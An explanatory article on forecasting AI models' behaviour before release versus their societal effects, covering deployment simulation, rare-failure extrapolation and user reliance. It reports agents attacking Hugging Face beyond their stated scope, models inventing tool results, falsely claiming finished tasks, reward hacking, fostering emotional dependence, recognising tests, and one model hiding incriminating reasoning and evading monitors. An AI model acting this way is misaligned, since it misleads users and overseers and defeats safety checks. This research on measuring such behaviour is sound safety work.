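# Predicting an AI model's behaviour and predicting its effects on society

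## What is the difference between predicting a model's behaviour and predicting its effects on society?

Predicting a model's behaviour means predicting its outputs, such as how often a chatbot will state something false or how many tumours an image reader will miss. Its effects on society are what changes for patients, workers, schools or markets once people use it. A developer can run a model on thousands of test inputs before anyone relies on it, but nobody can test its effects on a profession or a labour market in advance in the same way.

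Colonoscopy is a well-documented example of the gap. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, while detection software flags suspicious spots. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Another trial, with 1,058 patients, found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1%. Hospitals therefore had good evidence of what the software did and how much more doctors found with it, but the trials did not measure how the same doctors would perform without it. One before-and-after study later reported that detection in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become routine.

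We still don't know whether the software caused that fall. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed over the same period, and Sánchez treats the result as a hypothesis to test. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. The experienced doctors stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. But the study included only 13 doctors, and for the experienced group the 95% confidence interval on the odds of detection after removal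 runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a moderate loss of skill is still possible. Studying the software more closely could not have settled the question, because the uncertainty was about what doctors do after months of working with it.

### Two kinds of forecast

A behaviour forecast is a prediction of what a model will output, or how often, on a stated set of inputs. Write *M* for the model, *c* for the type of output of interest (a false statement, a refusal, a missed polyp) and *D* for the input distribution, meaning the mix of requests and situations that the system meets, with their relative frequencies. The forecast is then an estimate of

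*p*(*c* | *M*, *D*) = Σ *D*(*x*) · P(*M* gives an output of type *c* on input *x*),

where the sum runs over all inputs *x*. In words: take the model's rate of *c* on each kind of input, and weight it by how common that kind is.

The overall failure rate depends heavily on the weighting. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of medical conversations and in 0.1% of all others. If 5% of conversations are medical, the overall rate is 0.195%. If users find the chatbot useful for medical questions and the medical share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 0.67%, more than three times as high, even though the model has not changed. A failure rate therefore cannot serve as a forecast unless *D* is stated.

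An outcome forecast is a prediction of what will change for people, markets or institutions because a system is in use. The word "because" turns it into a comparison. If *Y* is the thing that matters (cancers caught, wages, trust in newspapers), the forecast concerns

effect of *M* = E[*Y* with *M* in use] − E[*Y* without *M*],

where E stands for the expected value. The term after the minus sign is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same people without the system. To estimate the effect, a forecaster needs more than *p*(*c* | *M*, *D*). He or she must also predict how *D* changes after release, what people do with the outputs, and what they would have done otherwise.

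Research on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, shows how much work these additions involve. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimated that ChatGPT reduced posting there by 15.6%. To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, the study compared the site with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was a less likely substitute. It was still unclear whether the effect was good or bad, since a site that loses its simplest questions to a chatbot may be better off. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), which covers 2020 to 2025, found that easy questions declined almost entirely on topics where the site already had plenty of material, while difficult questions increased. Someone who knew in 2022 exactly how well ChatGPT answered programming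 questions might have guessed some of this, but the size of the shift depended on programmers' habits.

Engineers have long drawn a similar distinction between verification and validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. Forecasts of a model's behaviour help with verification, but validation also requires some idea of outcomes. The same document describes forecasting societal impacts as one of the most central goals of risk assessment, and as very challenging.

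### Three layers of evaluation

A model's output affects society through the people who receive it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) builds this into a framework with three layers, capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The underlying idea comes from safety engineering, where testing each component separately works tolerably for a constrained industrial process but poorly when software and people interact freely. The paper uses misinformation as its running example.

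At the capability layer, evaluators test the system and its technical parts in isolation. To assess misinformation, they measure how likely the system is to produce false output. TruthfulQA, for example, uses open-ended questions to measure how often a model gives false answers it has learned from human writing. But falsehood alone doesn't reliably indicate harm, because hardly anyone will believe some false outputs, such as a synthetic video of a cat scuba diving.

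At the human interaction layer, evaluators study whether a system's outputs deceive the people using it or change what they believe. This depends on who the users are, what they already think, and whether the application labels its content as synthetic. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that labelling some items as fake makes people more willing to believe the items without a label.

The layer of systemic impact covers the larger structures around users, such as public trust in the media or the quality of shared knowledge. Effects at this layer depend partly on institutions that check facts. In May 2023, an AI-generated image led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly dipped. A capability test could have shown that an image generator can draw a convincing explosion, but not whether newsrooms would check the picture before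 using it.

In the notation above, capability evaluation provides behaviour forecasts, and the other two layers provide the additional information an outcome forecast needs. Some of that information can be gathered before release. Experimenters can test whether people fall for a synthetic news story before the generator goes on sale, and economists can study the effects of comparable older technologies. But Weidinger and colleagues hold that societal harms can be measured empirically only once a system is in use, because the effects need take-up and time to appear.

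They also gathered the safety evaluations of generative AI known to them up to October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer, while few covered human interaction or systemic impact. They did not claim the collection was complete, and it is now three years old. The imbalance is easy to understand, because a benchmark is far cheaper to run than a study of human subjects, let alone a study of a media system.

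### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Behaviour itself can also be hard to predict. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written at the AI company Anthropic, is an early statement of this difficulty. It starts from scaling laws, the regular relations between the resources used to train a model and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss falls along a power law as developers increase model size, data and computation together, and the fit holds over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore calculate fairly well, before training a model, what loss it will reach with a given budget.

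The company cannot tell from the loss which particular tasks the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any single task is a small part of that range, so performance on the task can jump while the average changes smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. Their main example is three-digit addition. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% of sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language understanding on which guessing yields 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. These models date from the beginning of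 the decade, so the results are evidence of how forecasts from loss fell short then and can't be used to judge what current systems can do.

The other half of the paper has held up better because it concerns inputs. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 for the game, and players discovered that the right prompts could get it to discuss any topic. The players supplied a different *D* from the one the designers had in mind.

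Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models on predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, a use they think nobody should adopt. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63% accuracy, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. They warn that the underlying data contain measurement errors and biases, so the figures are weak evidence about real courts. A behaviour forecast requires somebody to have named *c*, and before this experiment there was little reason to test a general language model for biased predictions of reoffending.

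According to the paper, predictable returns on scale encourage companies to build and release larger models, but what remains unpredictable makes it hard for those companies to anticipate the effects of a release.

### What harm does and does not prove about a system

If a model's outputs don't determine the outcomes, a bad outcome is weak evidence about the model that contributed to it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, applies this to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. He wants to reserve "misaligned" for a system that deviates from a target fixed beforehand. Harm alone then can't establish misalignment, because a system that meets its target may still do harm, by accident or through effects outside the model. A system may also violate its target without harming anyone.

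Großmann argues that the target must be set beforehand because intentions are not observable and people easily reconstruct them after the event. Otherwise, almost any harm can count as "unintended", and misalignment can be used to explain every failure, with no test that could refute the explanation. He draws a comparison with the law of negligence, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. He also imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers did severe damage decades later, a standard based only on consequences would make that system misaligned in retrospect, though its conduct would not have changed.

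METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the 2026 attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a "misalignment incident". One agent had stated that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but the agents went ahead anyway. METR's description is a judgement about the agents' behaviour, and it would still hold if the attack had had no effect.

Tailwind Labs is closer to the opposite case. The company gives away a popular toolkit for styling web pages and finds customers for its paid products through its documentation site. Its chief executive, in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, said that the toolkit was more popular than ever, but that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down by close to 80%. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* attributes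 the collapse to AI coding assistants, which let programmers use the toolkit without visiting the site. The figures are the chief executive's own, and some of the revenue might have been lost anyway. But if the account is right, the assistants hurt the company by doing what their users wanted, and retraining them to do it more faithfully would not bring the customers back.

Großmann also claims that alignment would be insufficient even if developers achieved it. He argues that several pieces of help, each permissible on its own, can together push an attack past the threshold of feasibility. For example, a small hacking group that would normally give up on an unfamiliar target might succeed if an AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts some existing code. He also cites experiments in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single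 agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. Another of his arguments extends the idea of performative prediction, in which deploying a predictor changes the data it is meant to predict, to human values. He argues that widespread use of AI may alter the standards by which people judge it.

The threshold argument seems stronger, since it depends only on harmless pieces of help being able to add up to harm. The group experiments are weaker evidence because, as Großmann concedes, none showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

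Control over behaviour still matters, and he calls alignment "an important form of risk control". *The Singapore Consensus* likewise describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for AI safety. Developers also have a practical reason to begin with behaviour. Weidinger and colleagues assign them the primary responsibility for evaluating the system itself because they know most about what they are building and have the most control over it. A developer can change a model and run the same test again to see whether *p*(*c* | *M*, *D*) has fallen, but cannot change and retest a newsroom or a hospital in this way.

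Großmann also objects that nobody can guarantee aligned behaviour across open-ended conditions. He cites mathematical results that no general procedure can verify such properties for sufficiently expressive systems. But those results concern guarantees, and a behaviour forecast only estimates a rate on a stated *D*. Developers can make the estimate more useful by bringing *D* closer to real use, for example through deployment simulation, which reruns recorded conversations with an unreleased model. His point about scale is stronger. At a hundred million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in a million still produces about a hundred failures daily, and the damage depends on who receives them and what those people do next.

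## How accurately can a model's behaviour be predicted before release?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes predicting indicators such as safety or accuracy rather than a chatbot's exact words. Nobody tries to predict the exact words, and doing so would be of little use, since people often want answers they could not have written themselves. The paper also warns against relying on a single average. In its example, six self-driving systems all score 62.5%, but one system's results depend mainly on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a passenger could tell beforehand which trips to avoid. The results of two of the other systems may follow no pattern.

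For chatbots, even a reliable average failure rate would be useful, but the usual safety tests don't provide one. Developers choose test prompts and old conversations that they expect to cause failures. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate on such prompts can be a poor guide to the rate in ordinary conversations. Deployment simulation instead tests the model on a sample of what people typed in real conversations. OpenAI has published the most detailed test of this method.

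### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step procedure. The researchers first draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the model already in service. They cut off each conversation after the sampled message and call what remains the prefix. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. For example, GPT-5.4 might answer a request to look up a train time that a user originally sent to GPT-5.2.

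In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones, settle on a grading prompt for each category, and have another model use these prompts to count how often each category occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast. After the release, the researchers check it by applying the same prompts to real conversations with the new model and comparing the rates.

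The simulation measures the new model's failure rate on the old model's conversations, written *p*(*c* | *M*<sub>new</sub>, *D*<sub>old</sub>) in the notation of the previous section. The researchers use this rate to estimate *p*(*c* | *M*<sub>new</sub>, *D*<sub>new</sub>), the failure rate on the conversations people will have with the new model.

Williams and colleagues tried this on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before replying. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface, so the measured rates may not apply to those uses.

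The researchers tracked 20 categories of model behaviour. Some are types of content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Others are forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 model graded the last reply in each conversation. For the deception categories, the grader also read the chain of thought behind that reply, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

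The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which cover nine of the forbidden-content categories with real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's, which takes no extra work and is hard to outperform when successive models behave alike.

### How good were the forecasts?

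The simulation did best at predicting whether the real rate of a category of forbidden content would rise or fall between releases. In 13 cases the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), against 7 (54%) for the older tests, Challenging Prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% but not the number of cases.

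Three of the six misses by the older tests were ties. All the models involved had a perfect score for extremism, so the tests could not predict a direction. That is a weakness in a forecasting method, but it differs from predicting the wrong direction. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the gap narrowed to 20 against 16 out of 27. Only the cases from GPT-5.4 were forecasts in the ordinary sense, because the researchers simulated the earlier releases after the fact.

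The size of the rates was harder to predict. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 pairs, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

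This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and any method that roughly identifies the common ones will score well. In the rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, the correlation between the simulated forecasts and the outcomes is about 0.88. Reusing the GPT-5.2 rates as forecasts gives a correlation of about 0.87.

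Their formal test points the same way. For each category, they scored a forecast *p* against the *K* bad replies found among *N* real ones, using

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

A forecast gets a higher, and therefore worse, score if it gave the observed count a lower probability. The simulation scored better than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The one-sided *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

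The table shows some of the forecasts behind this result. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
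| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. But it also predicted far too few fabricated facts, and this error almost exactly cancelled the gain in the average score. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. They suspect a fixed bias in the pipeline, which would reduce accuracy most where rates barely changed. The split is useful for finding the fault, but developers can't use it before a release because they don't yet know which rates will change. The assumption of no change is also bound to look poor on categories chosen because their rates changed.

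The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results in the table come from this second set.

The March forecasts did not significantly beat either rival method (*p* = 0.64 against unchanged rates and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts). The April forecasts beat Challenging Prompts, with *p* = 0.006. The researchers then found two mistakes in their analysis that had both made the simulation look better, and correcting them raised the *p*-value to 0.047. Because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they don't count this result as confirmation. To their credit, they published all three stages. The simulation is probably better than Challenging Prompts at forecasting rates,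 but it has not yet shown an overall advantage over assuming that rates will stay the same.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the training was meant to encourage. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit would have given warning if it had existed at the time.

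For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current pipeline.

To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 through the simulator again, this time on prefixes from its own real conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

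forecast / real rate = (rerun / real rate) × (forecast / rerun).

The rerun uses the right model and conversations, so if its rate differs from the real one by more than chance, the simulator must differ from the live service, perhaps because a tool returns something different. This difference in rates is the environment error. The other factor compares the same model in the same simulator on old and new conversations, so it measures the input-shift error, the part due to changes in what people ask.

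The simulated environment caused most of the large errors. According to Williams and colleagues, the largest error with a perfect simulator would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the simulator must have contributed a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main problem was that they didn't use the same software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since changed this.

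OpenAI calls the finding good news because a simulator is easier to improve than a forecast of what people will ask. That seems right, but the simulator error and the input-shift error can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a better simulator could make some individual forecasts worse until the input-shift error also falls.

Some of the prediction error may also be unavoidable. Rates varied from week to week while the same model was in service, and for the median category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) during the same weeks, so changes in users' requests may explain only part of the variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have sampled the most recent conversations rather than conversations from a long period.

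Simulation is much harder when the model is a coding agent, which uses tools to edit files and run commands over hundreds of steps. An unreleased agent can't safely repeat those steps on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second language model simulate the response to each command. They gave it the original session, the code as it was then, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

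The test used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge model compared a real ending with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time with all the aids in place and 11.6% without them; guessing would give 50%. The judge was itself based on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against it over eight rounds, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed.

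### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has begun to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would break the company's harassment policy. It described the forecasting pipeline as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. The figure covers the model's replies before filters and other safeguards act, so users should see fewer violations.

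OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) changed the method by comparing a simulation of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a simulation of GPT-5.5 on the same conversations, so that a bias common to both cancels out. It predicted about the same level of violations overall, with two statistically significant changes. Forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The significance threshold was 10%, with no correction for testing several categories, so one of the two changes could easily be due to chance.

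The card also gives a median simulation error of 1.2-fold, from rerunning GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. This isn't comparable with the 1.5-fold error of the earlier forecasts, because it measures only the environment error and leaves out any change in what people ask.

The card does not check the April forecasts, because OpenAI had changed the pipeline too much to compare its estimates for GPT-5.5 fairly with the real rates. The harassment figures show how large an effect such changes can have. The July card puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the April estimate for GPT-5.5, yet it reports no significant difference between the two models in this category. Most of the drop must therefore come from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment. Developers can learn from a wrong forecast only if they can still make the same measurement after release, which is the purpose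 of the fifth step. OpenAI said it would prioritise such checks in future cards.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move from hard prompts to ordinary traffic. He thinks it hardly matters that a determined user can extract a hateful statement if such statements are rare in practice. That is reasonable for hate or harassment, where the harm grows roughly with the number of bad replies, but much less so for help with a weapon, where one reply to the wrong person could do more harm than all the others in the sample combined.

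Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's study because the conversations are private. As a partial substitute, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. The forecasts are a rough guide at best, but they are surprisingly useful given that the conversations were with older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It is not known whether the method would work as well for another company's models.

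### Tests that a model can recognise

Another advantage of realistic conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. A model may reason in its chain of thought that it is probably being evaluated, and then behave better than it would with a real user. Recognising a test in this way is called evaluation awareness. A larger test doesn't correct the resulting distortion, because the additional prompts carry the same cues and produce the same unusually good behaviour.

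OpenAI trained its o3 model to follow written rules against scheming. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company warned that the figures might be confounded because the model may also have become better at noticing when it was being tested.

Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses from real conversations, simulated ones and a range of standard evaluations, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 which were tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the cues were obvious, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py.

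A test's format can be obvious without changing how the model behaves, and in a mathematics competition it would hardly matter. The model's chains of thought are better evidence. In the two groups of alignment tests, which look for scheming and reward hacking, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It said outright in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of test cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

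These results are for GPT-5.2, and later models may be better at spotting a simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks by the company's staff, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instruct it to. The drop in flags could therefore reflect less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to detect. Deployment simulation has this problem wherever its grading depends on reading the model's reasoning.

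Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, judged that Astra's evaluation awareness was so high that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to the news site Transformer. Evaluation awareness may affect the simulation on real coding tasks less, but the figures for GPT-5.2 can't show that it does.

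### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are too rare for any replay of conversations to catch. Suppose a model fails on one query in a million, independently each time. The chance that it gets through a million queries without a failure is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 37%,

so there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. In a test of 10,000 queries the chance is only 1%, and over ten million queries it is more than 99.99%. A clean test is correspondingly weak evidence. If 10,000 queries produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 before the clean result became surprising at the usual 5% level. The calculation also assumes independence, which breaks down once people start sharing a prompt that works.

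OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is also limited in how rare a behaviour it can detect. It covered about 700,000 real conversations after the release of GPT-5.4 and found no new kind. A behaviour that occurred once in 35,000 replies should have appeared about 20 times in that sample, and Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. They could check that assumption on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

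Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures that have not yet occurred in testing. A model's replies to the same request vary, so it may refuse a dangerous request once and still comply on the five-hundredth attempt. They call the probability that a query produces the bad behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A thousand queries that all drew a refusal may have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest of these help estimate how high the probabilities would be in a larger set.

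The forecast concerns *Q*(*n*), the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. For 1,000 queries, *Q*(1,000) is roughly the level of the worst one. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values. They then borrow a result from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. The largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three types of distribution. If the type is the one called Gumbel, the share *S* of queries that score above ψ obeys

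log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

for high scores, where *a* is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, set *S* to 1/*n* for the larger *n* of interest, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

An invented example shows how the risk grows with the number of queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log *p* falls from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. On the fitted line, it falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries, so the next two values are 2.25 and 1.69. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 180 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 50, although no query in the test came near that level.

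Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used small subsets to forecast the worst query in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% did.

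A factor of ten is a generous margin, and predictions that fell outside it could be far off. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one, which is more reassuring because underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for safety.

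Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this can be calculated without generating thousands of replies. Real users could receive the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the researchers sampled replies repeatedly and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

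They also calculated the risk over a whole deployment. If the elicitation probabilities of the *n* queries are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>).

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the same calculation as for the one-in-a-million failure. The chance that at least one query succeeds can approach certainty even if no single query is likely to, so a developer who checks only whether some prompt reliably breaks the model could miss a considerable risk.

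### The same questions, one reply at a time

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. A developer could try to meet this condition by drawing the test set from past use. But an attacker who gets a refusal will rewrite the request, and the rewritten queries are no longer random draws from the original distribution. The method also depends on the ten highest scores being typical of the extreme tail, which a small test set may not reach. The researchers checked extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular chatbot receives billions of queries.

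Deployment simulation assumes less about rare events because it doesn't extrapolate to them, but its inputs also come from the past. This caused only small input-shift errors in the GPT-5 series, whose models followed one another within about seven months and did broadly the same things for the same users. Williams and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence about a model with substantially new abilities or tools, because old conversations contain no requests for things that the old model couldn't do.

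The simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, which suggests that one reply is enough for many of the 20 categories. It is less likely to be enough for categories such as emotional reliance, where the model encourages a harmful dependence on itself. GPT-5.4 did this in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, while the forecast was 10.6. The simulator may account for some of that gap. But a user who comes to depend on a chatbot over several weeks will also write messages unlike those in the old model's records, and replaying those records can't produce them.

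## Why would perfect knowledge of a model's outputs still leave its effects uncertain?

Suppose a developer had a table that listed, for every possible input, how likely a model was to give each possible reply. The developer would not need simulators and could find even the rarest failures. But the table would not be enough to forecast outcomes, because those also depend on what people ask, how they use the replies and what they would have done without the model.

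### Who adopts it, and for what

A complete table of a model's outputs gives the reply to each request but not how often people will make it, which depends on who adopts the system. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that use of AI advice varies with age, education, profession and culture. Some users ask a chatbot as well as a doctor or lawyer, while others ask it because they can't afford a professional. If two people ask the same question about chest pain and get the same reassuring answer, that answer is much more dangerous for the one who has no doctor's appointment the next morning, and the developer couldn't tell from the text which person that is.

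The same problem arises when the user is an institution. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses software that helps hospitals, courts, schools and welfare offices make decisions about people. Its performance can vary widely even between places that seem alike, so buyers often can't rely on a vendor's figures. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that alerts hospital staff to sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Outside researchers found that it had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it had raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Even if the vendor had published the program's output for every conceivable patient, a hospital would still have needed to know which patients it was going to treat.

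### How far people rely on it

Frequent alerts can also tire staff until they stop responding. Sometimes people pay little attention to a system from the start. Liu and colleagues describe a large randomised pilot that gave caseworkers a tool to suggest the most effective employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even excellent suggestions could have done little for the jobseekers.

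People can also rely on a system too much. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "AI delegation" to mean basing a consequential decision on an AI's recommendation with little checking, comparison or thought. Asking a chatbot for background information doesn't count. They concede that nobody knows how common delegation is, since most studies measure what people intend to do or say they do. Older research on automation doesn't provide a simple rule either, because people relied too heavily on machines in some settings and, in others, rejected them after seeing an error.

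A model's effects can depend heavily on how much users check its answers. In an invented example, an assistant makes errors in 5% of its answers, and people use it 10 million times and catch 80% of the errors. Its successor makes errors in 2% of its answers, so people use it more and check it less. The number of uncaught errors is *N* × *e* × (1 − *k*), where *N* is the number of uses, *e* is the error rate and *k* is the share of errors that users catch.

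| | First assistant | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million |
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Errors | 500,000 | 800,000 |
| Share that users catch | 80% | 40% |
| Uncaught errors | 100,000 | 480,000 |

The successor is more accurate, but its users miss nearly five times as many errors. The error rate fell to 0.4 times its old value, while the number of uses quadrupled and the share of errors that users miss tripled, from 20% to 60%. Together these changes multiply the number of missed errors by 0.4 × 4 × 3 = 4.8, and a perfect forecast of the model's behaviour would predict only the 0.4. To keep the number of missed errors at 100,000, users would have to catch 87.5% of the successor's errors, compared with the 80% they caught when errors were more common.

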